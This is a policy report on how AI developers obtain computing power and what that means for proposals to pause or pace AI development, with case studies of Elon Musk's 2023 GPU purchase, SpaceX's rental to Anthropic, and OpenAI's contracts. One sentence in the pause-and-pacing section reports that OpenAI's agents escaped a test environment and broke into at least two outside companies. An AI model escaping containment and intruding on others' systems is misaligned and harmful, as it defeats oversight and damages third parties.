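# How AI developers acquire computing power, and what it means for calls to pause AI development

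## How developers obtain computing power, and what a pause would restrict

Modern AI depends on very large amounts of computing power, or compute. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and run their models on hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. Since 2023, some researchers, executives and legislators have called for a pause or slowdown in AI development, and many of their proposals would work by restricting compute. Some of the people and companies behind these calls were acquiring more compute at the time. The practical effect of a pause would depend on where the hardware comes from, who owns it, and which of its uses were restricted.

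### Training, inference and experiments

An AI chip is a processor used mainly to do the arithmetic of AI models. Prominent examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and one company in Taiwan manufactures almost all AI chips, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

Developers need so many chips because training a language model takes so much arithmetic. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and is trained on text split into small pieces, called tokens. For each token, the model computes a prediction, and a further computation works out how to change the parameters to improve later predictions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission's research service, estimates that the prediction takes about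 two arithmetic operations per parameter and the correction about four. One such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), so a training run takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token. By this rule, training Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed near 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak would have needed about 3,000 years.

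Inference is the computation that runs a finished model, for customers or inside the company. It needs only the prediction step, so one answer takes very little computation. But OpenAI has around a billion users, and Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that inference took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Training works best on one large cluster of closely connected chips, whereas a developer can spread inference over many smaller sites. Both use largely the same chips. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its Claude models on the same three families of hardware. An inspector who counts the chips in a building therefore does not learn whether they are being used for training or inference.

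The other half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development, and training released models was probably a small part of that. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs for its released models. Their estimates for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 23% and 12%. The rest of the money went to experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. The sample is only three companies, and the figures measure spending rather than computing operations, but final runs took a minority of the spending at all three companies despite their very different sizes.

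The line between training and inference is also blurry. In reinforcement learning, now a common stage of training, the model makes many attempts at a task and the training procedure rewards the successful ones. Most of the computation in this stage goes to generating the attempts, which is the same process as inference but is done to train the model.

### From chip design to electricity

The supply chain begins with chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD. These two companies have tens of thousands of employees, and a leading chip takes a year or longer to design, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide by the policy institute IAPS. The designer sends its files to a fabrication plant, or fab, which builds the circuits on discs of extremely pure silicon called wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC controls about 90% of the most advanced fabrication.

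The chip also needs memory that can supply data as fast as the circuits use it. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory. TSMC then joins logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon, a step called advanced packaging. Logic fabrication takes place about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging about 8 weeks before.

Few firms control these steps, largely because of cost and accumulated skill. A manufacturer has to pay for a plant before it can sell anything from it, and the plant needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Small defects ruin chips, so an experienced manufacturer gets more saleable chips from each wafer than a newcomer would. Modern AI chips also need denser connections than ordinary packaging can provide. Large customers book the scarce capacity early. According to TrendForce analysts cited in I-Connect007's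 *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, Nvidia secured wafers, packaging and memory ahead of its rivals, while Google moved later and ran short of components.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the tightest constraint in the AI chip supply chain in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory has been since then. All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, because phones and personal computers use that too. These designers could therefore get more logic by outbidding phone makers, but had to wait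 for new factories to get more memory.

More firms are involved after packaging. Server manufacturers mount the chips in racks, often as intermediaries between Nvidia and the final customer, and the racks go into data centres. Large data centres take years to secure, permit and build, according to the market-research firm IDC (2026). Electricity is the last input, and developers now state their capacity in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI, has about 340 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost about $12.9 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the trends that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) documents continue, the leading system of 2030 will need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 GW. OpenAI paused a data-centre project in the United Kingdom in April 2026, citing electricity costs and regulatory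 uncertainty, according to the think tank interface.

### Buying, renting, reserving, leasing and designing

The most direct way to obtain compute is to buy chips outright. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has done this, as have Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, which together accounted for around half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Delivery time depends mainly on the buyer's place in the queue. Fabrication and packaging take about four months, and *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) assumes a further six weeks to six months between Nvidia's sale of a chip and its first use. A chip that TSMC has not yet started making is therefore about five to ten months from first use, assuming free capacity at every step and a building with power ready for it.

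OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which own data centres and sell the use of them. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory get a share of the chips their parent companies own. Developers can rent hardware very quickly if it is already running. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take over the whole capacity of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, within the month.

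Finished clusters of that size are scarce, so developers also reserve capacity years ahead. They sign purchase commitments, which are contracts to pay for future compute and may be firm, conditional or cancellable. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon covers up to 5 GW, with nearly 1 GW due by the end of 2026. Its 5 GW agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom starts to deliver capacity in 2027. The provider usually owns the hardware, and much of it has not been built when the parties sign.

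A developer can also lease chips from a financing vehicle, a company that investors set up solely to own them. The vehicle borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to the developer for a set number of years, so the developer can use them without paying the full price upfront. The vehicle carries the debt instead of the developer, and its lenders can usually claim the chips if the payments stop. This arrangement doesn't speed up delivery, because the vehicle has to buy from the same manufacturers as everyone else.

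Finally, a company can design its own chip, as Google did with the TPU and Amazon with Trainium. Both own most of the chips they design, though Google has begun to sell TPUs to outside buyers such as Anthropic. Broadcom, Google's partner, shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Designing a chip is the slowest way to begin, because it takes a year or more before the first wafer is made. The company avoids Nvidia's prices but still depends on TSMC and the three memory makers.

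In most of these arrangements, one company owns the chips and another uses them, so the information needed to check a restriction is split between them. A cloud company knows from its billing records how many chips a customer rents and for how many hours. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifies these records as a monitoring tool that regulators could use today, though each provider's records cover only its own customers. The developer knows much better than the cloud company what the chips were computing.

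### How long a training run takes

The number of chips determines how quickly a developer can finish a given training run. Erben and colleagues set out the arithmetic, and the European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives the same formula to developers who must estimate their own totals:

**training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × seconds**

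The third factor is needed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for results from other chips. Erben and colleagues put this factor at 20% to 60% for language models, and the Uptime Institute's *GPU utilization is a confusing metric* (2025) puts it at 35% to 45% for well-optimised models.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and achieves 40% of that peak. The cluster performs 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days. With 220,000 such chips, the number at Colossus 1, the same run would take about 13 days.

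The total in this example is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025. The two durations are less typical. Leading runs usually last two to four months, and Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. A company with 220,000 chips would be unlikely to stop after 13 days. In 90 days it could reach about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the 5 × 10²⁶ of Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026.

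A pause that limits only one factor in this formula leaves developers free to increase the others. A developer with a fixed number of chips can train for longer, or switch to a less precise number format, which typically doubles the peak speed. A cap on total FLOP would prevent the longer run, and also any gain in compute from switching formats if the rule counts every operation equally. But a fixed cap would still permit more capable models each year, because methods improve. Epoch's central estimate is that the compute needed for a given result falls about threefold a year.

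### What a restriction could target

A limit on training runs would forbid any run that uses more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Several laws already use such thresholds to trigger reporting requirements. Ansari argues that compute is suited to this kind of limit because large runs need visible infrastructure, governments can deny access to chips, and operations can be counted. The limit would still allow inference and all experiments below the threshold.

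A government could instead regulate how a developer divides its compute among uses. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the example of a rule requiring 70% to serve outside customers and 25% to go to safety research with published results. The chips would stay in use and continue to generate revenue, and only the share for building stronger models would shrink. Because the hardware is the same for every use, the group would place auditors inside the companies to check how the compute is used.

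A ban on new data centres would limit the future supply of computing power, but developers could still train on the clusters they already have. The ban would also affect many users besides AI laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The think tank IFP objects to such bans because it says they would slow AI research while also depriving society of new computing resources for other problems.

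Limits on chip production would be just as broad, with the advantage that a government would have to deal with only a handful of manufacturers. Chips already in use would keep working, and those already being made would keep reaching customers for months unless the limits covered them too.

Restrictions on releasing models need not limit a developer's computing power. A developer barred from selling a new model can still train it and use it internally, and can use the chips that would have served customers for research instead. IFP lists a widening gap between what a company has and what the public can use as one of the risks of fast AI progress.

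### Pause and pacing

A pause halts the training of more capable models for a set or open-ended time. Pacing slows the rate at which models become more capable without halting training. The term "pacing" became common in July 2026 through "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the statement when Nolan (2026) reported on it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

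The AI Futures Project's scheme could either slow or pause development, depending on the share of compute that must serve outside customers. A 70% share would slow development, while a 100% share would amount to a pause because it would prevent all frontier training. The group concedes that engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run even at 100%.

Others distinguish more sharply between pacing and a pause. Daniel Eth, whom thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes of a car, and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine onto it. IFP finds the term "pacing" vague and proposes a conditional version. A government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research (research that AI systems carry out) are too dangerous, and compute would move to other uses only once a company crossed that threshold. Progress under this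 rule might still be much faster than it is now, so the rule is a far weaker demand than a pause.

After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into at least two outside companies, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development". A company can end its own pause whenever it chooses, whereas an industry-wide pause would also require its rivals to stop. Unless that pause also covered chip production or construction, companies would keep receiving the hardware they had ordered while training was stopped, building up what critics of a pause call a compute overhang.

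## Elon Musk: signing the 2023 pause letter and buying 10,000 GPUs

The best-known case of someone calling for an AI pause while acquiring computing power is Elon Musk's in spring 2023. On 29 March, his name appeared on an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI models. Thirteen days later, Business Insider reported that he had bought about 10,000 GPUs for an AI project at Twitter, which he had taken over the year before. The purchase was small by later standards, as Musk's AI business has since built some of the world's largest clusters. In 2026, it began renting a large part of them to a competitor.

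### What the letter asked for

The letter came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) covered the letter's release, and it later gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (FLI, 2023), called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. The laboratories would use the time to agree on safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

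Two passages in the letter dealt with compute directly. The signatories wanted new regulators to track "large pools of computational capability". They also quoted OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models, and said that this point had come. But they did not ask anyone to stop buying chips, and wrote that they were not seeking a pause on AI development in general.

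The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" or include a method of verification. Two days after its release, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, so that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It gave no figure for the threshold, but said that only a very small group of developers could train such models. The institute's staff had written the letter with advice from AI researchers, and the other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. Musk had given money to the institute, but by this account he had no part in the wording.

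### What Musk bought

Business Insider's report of 11 April relied on anonymous sources. According to Digital Trends, two people familiar with the matter said that the project involved about 10,000 GPUs and had cost tens of millions of dollars. They described it as an early-stage large language model that Twitter might use to improve its search or advertising. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project* recounted that one source told Business Insider the purchase showed Musk was "committed" to the project. Twitter had also hired two researchers, Igor Babuschkin and Manuel Kroiss, from Google's DeepMind. Twitter did not respond to Fox Business's request for comment.

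Several basic facts about the purchase never became public. Tom's Hardware noted that nobody outside Twitter knew which chips it had obtained. Data Center Dynamics could not tell whether the buyer was Musk himself or Twitter, and no report named the supplier. The most specific order date reported is "in recent months", in SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk secretly working on AI despite calling for six-month development pause* (2023). Musk may therefore have ordered the chips before or after he signed the letter, or in several batches.

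Some outlets also got the number wrong. Analytics Vidhya, for example, printed 100,000 GPUs. At the reported cost of tens of millions of dollars, that would be less than $1,000 per chip, far too cheap for data-centre hardware. With 10,000 chips, the cost would be a few thousand dollars each. Even this is low for Nvidia's H100, which sold for roughly $30,000 at the time, so either the chips were an older type or the sources' cost estimate was rough.

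### Did the purchase contradict the letter?

Some critics concluded that Musk wanted his competitors to stop so that he could catch up. Reid Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI alongside Musk, told CNBC that some supporters of the letter wanted the industry's leaders to "slow down" so that they themselves "can speed up". *Elon Musk's AI ambitions for Twitter* (Business Insider, 2023) called Musk's plea at least partly a business move.

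The dates are consistent with this. On 28 February, a month before the letter came out, Prakash (2023) reported that Musk was recruiting for a rival to ChatGPT. A halt to training beyond GPT-4 would have mainly affected OpenAI, whereas Twitter had no comparable model to stop training. Musk therefore stood to gain from a pause, but that does not show he signed for that reason, and his own account suggests otherwise. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, reported that he told a conference in France in June 2023, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause", and added that he had wanted to put his view on record. If that is true, he cannot have been counting on the letter to hold OpenAI back. But he said it after the criticism had appeared, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in March.

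The remark also suggests that Musk was hedging. He may have wanted a general pause, expected the others to refuse, and prepared to compete with them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the difficulty at the time as a collective action problem, in which a developer that stops alone falls behind without stopping anyone else. Hedging would be consistent with the letter, because FLI asked for a pause that covered all key actors and did not ask any company to stop by itself. The timing fits this explanation less well, because Musk was recruiting before the other laboratories had seen the letter. At most, he was preparing for a refusal that he expected. The purchase does not show which motive he had, since someone who is hedging and someone who wants to catch up would order the same chips.

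Whatever Musk's motives, buying GPUs did not violate the central demand of FLI's letter, which was to pause training runs beyond GPT-4. Whether 10,000 GPUs could have completed such a run within the proposed six-month pause depends on which chips he bought, and that detail is missing. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would have matched that total in about two months. The A100, Nvidia's previous leading chip, has less than a third of the H100's speed, so 10,000 of them would have needed about six months.

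Musk founded a separate AI company, xAI, in 2023. It launched its first model, Grok-1, in November, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which described Musk's rocket company and its AI business to investors before it went public. Grok-1 would not have broken the six-month pause even if every laboratory had accepted it, because a pause starting in March would have ended by November and xAI's own benchmark results placed the model behind GPT-4.

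The purchase is harder to reconcile with the rest of the letter. Musk had signed a call to step back from a "dangerous race" that he was now entering. He had also endorsed a limit on the growth of compute for new models, although OpenAI had originally suggested this limit only for the most advanced developers, and Twitter was not yet one of them.

The episode also shows why the demand for verification would have been hard to meet. Musk bought about as many GPUs as Microsoft had put into the supercomputer it built for OpenAI in 2020, 10,000, but the public learned of the purchase only because two people talked to a reporter. During a pause, other laboratories would have had no official way to find out that the cluster existed or what it was being used to train.

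### From Twitter to Colossus

Musk later combined the companies involved. xAI acquired X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. By then xAI had built Colossus and much of a second site, Colossus II, in the Memphis area.

SpaceX says the first cluster at Colossus was running 122 days after work began, and the first at Colossus II after 91 days. xAI built Colossus in the shell of an existing factory. SpaceX compares these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on an empty site. The comparison somewhat favours SpaceX, because the benchmark includes putting up a building and SpaceX's figures cover only the first cluster at each site. Both times are still shorter than the six-month pause that FLI proposed. A developer with chips, power equipment and a suitable building could have built a new cluster during such a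 pause and had it ready for training when the pause ended.

The two sites supplied about 1 GW of compute by June 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that SpaceX's total had reached 1.4 GW, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier, and that work on Colossus II was continuing.

SpaceX's capital spending on AI, mostly for long-lived assets such as chips and data centres, was $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. That first-quarter spending came to about $86 million a day, roughly what the 10,000 GPUs for Twitter had reportedly cost in total. Spending doubled to $15.8 billion in the second quarter, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026).

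xAI owned its clusters and was now part of SpaceX, which was selling shares, so SpaceX had to disclose far more about them than anyone had about the 2023 purchase. Its filing gives power capacity, build times, spending and the main terms of its largest rental. The filing was written for investors, though, and does not break down how much computation went into each model.

### Renting to a rival

In May 2026, SpaceX signed contracts to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok. The contracts cover about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs across both Colossus sites, more than thirty times the number Musk reportedly bought in 2023. Anthropic counted more than 220,000 of these at Colossus 1, which leaves up to about 100,000 at Colossus II, where SpaceX was training its next model, Grok-5.

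Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. That is about $3,850 per GPU per month, or a little over $5 an hour, including the accompanying processors, storage and networking. The total over the full term would be nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

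Most of that amount is not guaranteed. In the first version of the filing, which Willison (2026) quoted on 20 May, SpaceX said that either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The amended version of 1 June adds that this right begins only after the first three months. From then on, each side can count on about 90 days of service or payment at any time, worth roughly $3.75 billion, or about a twelfth of the contracts' headline value.

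Under these terms, SpaceX rents computing power to a rival, which complicates any pause that covers only one company. If Anthropic alone stopped training and gave up the capacity, SpaceX would have 325,000 more GPUs ninety days later, for training Grok or for another customer. SpaceX told investors that the arrangement lets it move the capacity back to its own projects if it needs to. If SpaceX stopped training and Anthropic did not, SpaceX could rent out the chips it no longer needed for Grok. Either way, the hardware would keep running, and a company that paused alone might pass its compute to a competitor.

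Anthropic's announced use for the chips does little to change this. Its compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote in May that the Colossus capacity would go to inference, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). But running inference there frees Anthropic's other chips for training. An inspector who found only inference at Colossus would still have to check Anthropic's other sites to know whether the company was training a new model.

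A limit on each company's compute would also need a rule for whether rented chips count towards the owner or the user. If they counted towards the owner, Anthropic could expand by renting, and SpaceX would appear to have far more compute for Grok than it does. If they counted towards the user, SpaceX could keep a large reserve under its customers' limits and take it back with 90 days' notice. Regulators could avoid both problems by counting chips by user and requiring advance notice of any transfer, but they would need to see the rental contracts.

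The rental gives regulators an extra point of control. SpaceX operates the data centres and could suspend the service, so a government could enforce an order against Anthropic without relying on Anthropic to obey it. However, SpaceX has conflicting interests in reporting a violation by Anthropic. It would lose rent, but might gain chips for its own models. Anthropic also has good reason to keep the details of its work hidden from a competitor. An independent auditor would have fewer conflicts.

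SpaceX also has a growing financial stake in its rival's demand for compute. One unnamed customer, apparently Anthropic, supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter (The Next Web, *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*). The full fee applied in the third quarter. Three months of it come to $3.75 billion, about half of the $7.56 billion that SpaceX's AI segment took in (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). By then, SpaceX was also leasing capacity to Google. A restriction that reduced Anthropic's need for chips would now cost SpaceX money, even if it did not apply to Grok. But a restriction that moved compute from training to inference might cost SpaceX very little, because its tenants could keep paying for the same hardware.

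### Endorsing a slowdown in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed publicly, and Musk followed with a post that read "Dario is right", as Brewster (2026) reported in *'Dario is right'*. Wheatley (2026) also treated the post as an endorsement in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

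Musk's post committed him to less than the 2023 letter had. The letter included a minimum length for the pause, a benchmark model, a demand for verification and a fallback if companies refused. His post included none of these, and the essay he endorsed called for pacing rather than a halt. In 2023 he had no model that a pause would have stopped, but by September 2026 he controlled one of the leading American developers and one of the largest stocks of AI chips.

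SpaceX was expanding that stock quickly. Its capital spending from July to September was $19.6 billion, Gerut reported. This figure covers the whole company, including rockets and satellites, but AI had accounted for about three-quarters of such spending at the start of the year. SpaceX had also agreed to buy Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion, and expected Cursor's data on how programmers work to help it train Grok. In its results for the quarter, the company renamed its AI segment "Super Intelligence". Analysts expected SpaceX's capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in the 2028 financial year.

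Two of the company's plans could also make a future restriction harder to enforce. SpaceX was planning to manufacture its own chips with Musk's car company Tesla and the chipmaker Intel. The project, called Terafab, had a long-term goal of producing one terawatt (1,000 GW) of computing hardware a year. SpaceX also hoped to begin launching satellites that carry AI chips as early as 2028. If Terafab succeeded, a government could no longer limit SpaceX's chip supply just by dealing with TSMC and the three memory makers, and inspectors could not visit chips in orbit. Both plans were at an early stage. In June, SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework for Terafab, without specific projects or a timetable, and SpaceX warned investors that its orbital data centres depended on unproven technology.

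This spending does not strictly contradict a call for pacing, because SpaceX could buy more chips, rent them out for inference and train its own models more slowly. But according to its published plans, it was training Grok-5 in June and expected later models to grow to several trillion parameters. Musk set no target for SpaceX in his post, so outsiders cannot tell from its purchases whether he has acted on his call.

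## OpenAI's expansion and the argument that a pause lets computing power pile up

In February 2023, a month before the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for developing advanced AI early because waiting would let more computing power accumulate before the first advanced systems arrived. Critics of a pause similarly argue that computing power would accumulate while training was stopped and be available when it restarted. The strength of their argument depends on how much hardware developers have already ordered and whether it would keep arriving during a pause. OpenAI's contracts are useful evidence on both points, because the company has ordered several times more capacity than it runs.

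### From one supplier to many

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its only cloud provider, so OpenAI could expand only as fast as Microsoft was willing to build. OpenAI now rents from many companies, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that this change has given it "compute certainty".

In late 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's new cloud work before a competitor could. OpenAI said it would spend $250 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* puts that agreement at about 7 GW. In April 2026, Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, which allowed OpenAI to make deals with Amazon and other rivals, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI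 Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

OpenAI's main alternative to Microsoft is Stargate, which OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced in January 2025 as a $500 billion venture to build data centres in the United States. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven locations that will serve OpenAI, with Oracle expected to own the hardware at five and SoftBank at two. OpenAI has agreed to pay Oracle $60 billion a year from 2027 to 2031, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Stargate has since become a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data-centre plans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), so a "Stargate" total in a headline may include capacity from outside the original venture.

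OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025 and took another 2 gigawatts from it in early 2026. It also has smaller contracts for other makes of chip, including one for 750 megawatts from the chipmaker Cerebras. In November, Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that OpenAI had a six-year agreement for 457 megawatts of AMD hardware from the cloud company TensorWave. OpenAI has also designed a chip for inference, called Jalapeño. Friar (2026) wrote in September, in *The Work Now Within Reach*, that OpenAI planned to start using it alongside Nvidia and AMD chips by the end of 2026.

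AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion, about three-quarters of it with Oracle and Microsoft. That total counts every contract at its full stated value, even where the value is an upper limit, so OpenAI may pay much less. OpenAI has not set out its terms in a public filing, and most of the contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms. Outsiders therefore know far less about how OpenAI could leave its contracts than about SpaceX's rental to Anthropic.

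### Chip suppliers that finance their customer

OpenAI's revenue does not cover this expansion. A presentation OpenAI prepared in July 2026 projected about $856 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In February, the company had given investors a figure of about $600 billion, though that may have covered only compute. It expected about $36 billion of revenue in 2026, well below the yearly payments to Oracle that begin in 2027. Over the five years through 2030, it expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in. The shortfall would be larger if partners were not financing much of the construction.

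Some of these partners sell chips. In October 2025, AMD granted OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys up to 6 GW of AMD chips and as AMD's share price rises. Nvidia and Amazon, whose chips OpenAI also uses, took part in OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in early 2026.

In August, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease in Pike County, Ohio, for about 8 GW of computing equipment. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build, own and operate the data centre, which will host only Nvidia hardware. Nvidia will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and provide credit support for the land, power and buildings of the first 4.25 GW, so lenders need not rely on OpenAI's finances alone. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* described a much larger possible guarantee that Nvidia had considered,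 of as much as $250 billion, in exchange for chip purchases and other considerations. Lilly (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* that the final version backs only the initial phase.

These arrangements give chipmakers a direct interest in OpenAI's growth. If a pause led OpenAI to abandon the Ohio site, Nvidia would lose chip sales and might have to cover some of the debt it had backed. It would have good reason to keep the site in use, with OpenAI or another tenant.

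### What runs, what is contracted and what is announced

Reports about OpenAI's capacity often mix working data centres with contracts and plans. The main figures are:

| Status | Capacity | Timing and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Running at the end of 2025 | about 1.9 GW | OpenAI's own estimate for all providers |
| Forecast to be running at the end of 2026 | 5–6 GW | Forecasts from outside the company |
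| Contracted in the US by April 2026 | over 10 GW | Most Stargate sites due by the end of 2028 |
| Contracted in Ohio, August 2026 | about 8 GW | 2028 to 2032, subject to permits and financing |
| Announced in Georgia, July 2026 | 3.2 GW | 2028 to 2032, financing unsettled |
| Target for 2030 | 30 GW | Includes capacity OpenAI has yet to secure |

Friar gave the 1.9 GW figure for 2025, along with 0.2 GW for 2023 and 0.6 GW for 2024, so power capacity roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI estimates that the 2025 capacity is equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which also cites the forecasts for the end of 2026. Even so, OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of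 the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The contracted total is much larger than what OpenAI can use now. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced in April that the company had passed its 2029 goal of securing 10 GW in the United States, and had added more than 3 GW in 90 days. "Secured" here means contracted. That month, Epoch AI found that only one of the seven Stargate sites was running, with about 0.6 GW. This was the site in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-5.5. Satellite images of the other sites showed foundations, steel frames or cleared land. Outside Stargate, a 636 MW Microsoft data centre near Atlanta probably supplies some of OpenAI's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026).

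The Georgia project, called Camellia, is at an earlier stage. w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026) reported that OpenAI is designing and developing the site itself instead of leasing it from an operator. County leaders value the project at $20 billion. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) describes a power contract with the local utility but says that "significant work remains" on design, financing and the operating model. The 30 GW target, which Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* reported in April, is even further off.

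Adding these rows together would give a misleading total, because some figures count only computing equipment while others include cooling and everything else on the site. The Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, for example, has 1.4 GW by the first measure and about 2 GW by the second.

OpenAI has also dropped projects, rejecting an expansion at Abilene and abandoning a site in Norway, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead*. It had forecast internally that its capacity would reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. The company reportedly discussed revising its expectations for 2027 after candidates who favoured restrictions on data centres won seats in November 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

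### How compute would pile up

Altman made his argument in the essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, which uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that is generally smarter than humans. He compared futures in which AGI arrives sooner or later, and in which AI then improves slowly or quickly. He thought an early arrival followed by slow improvement was safest, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang". The pause letter quoted the same essay on limiting the growth of compute.

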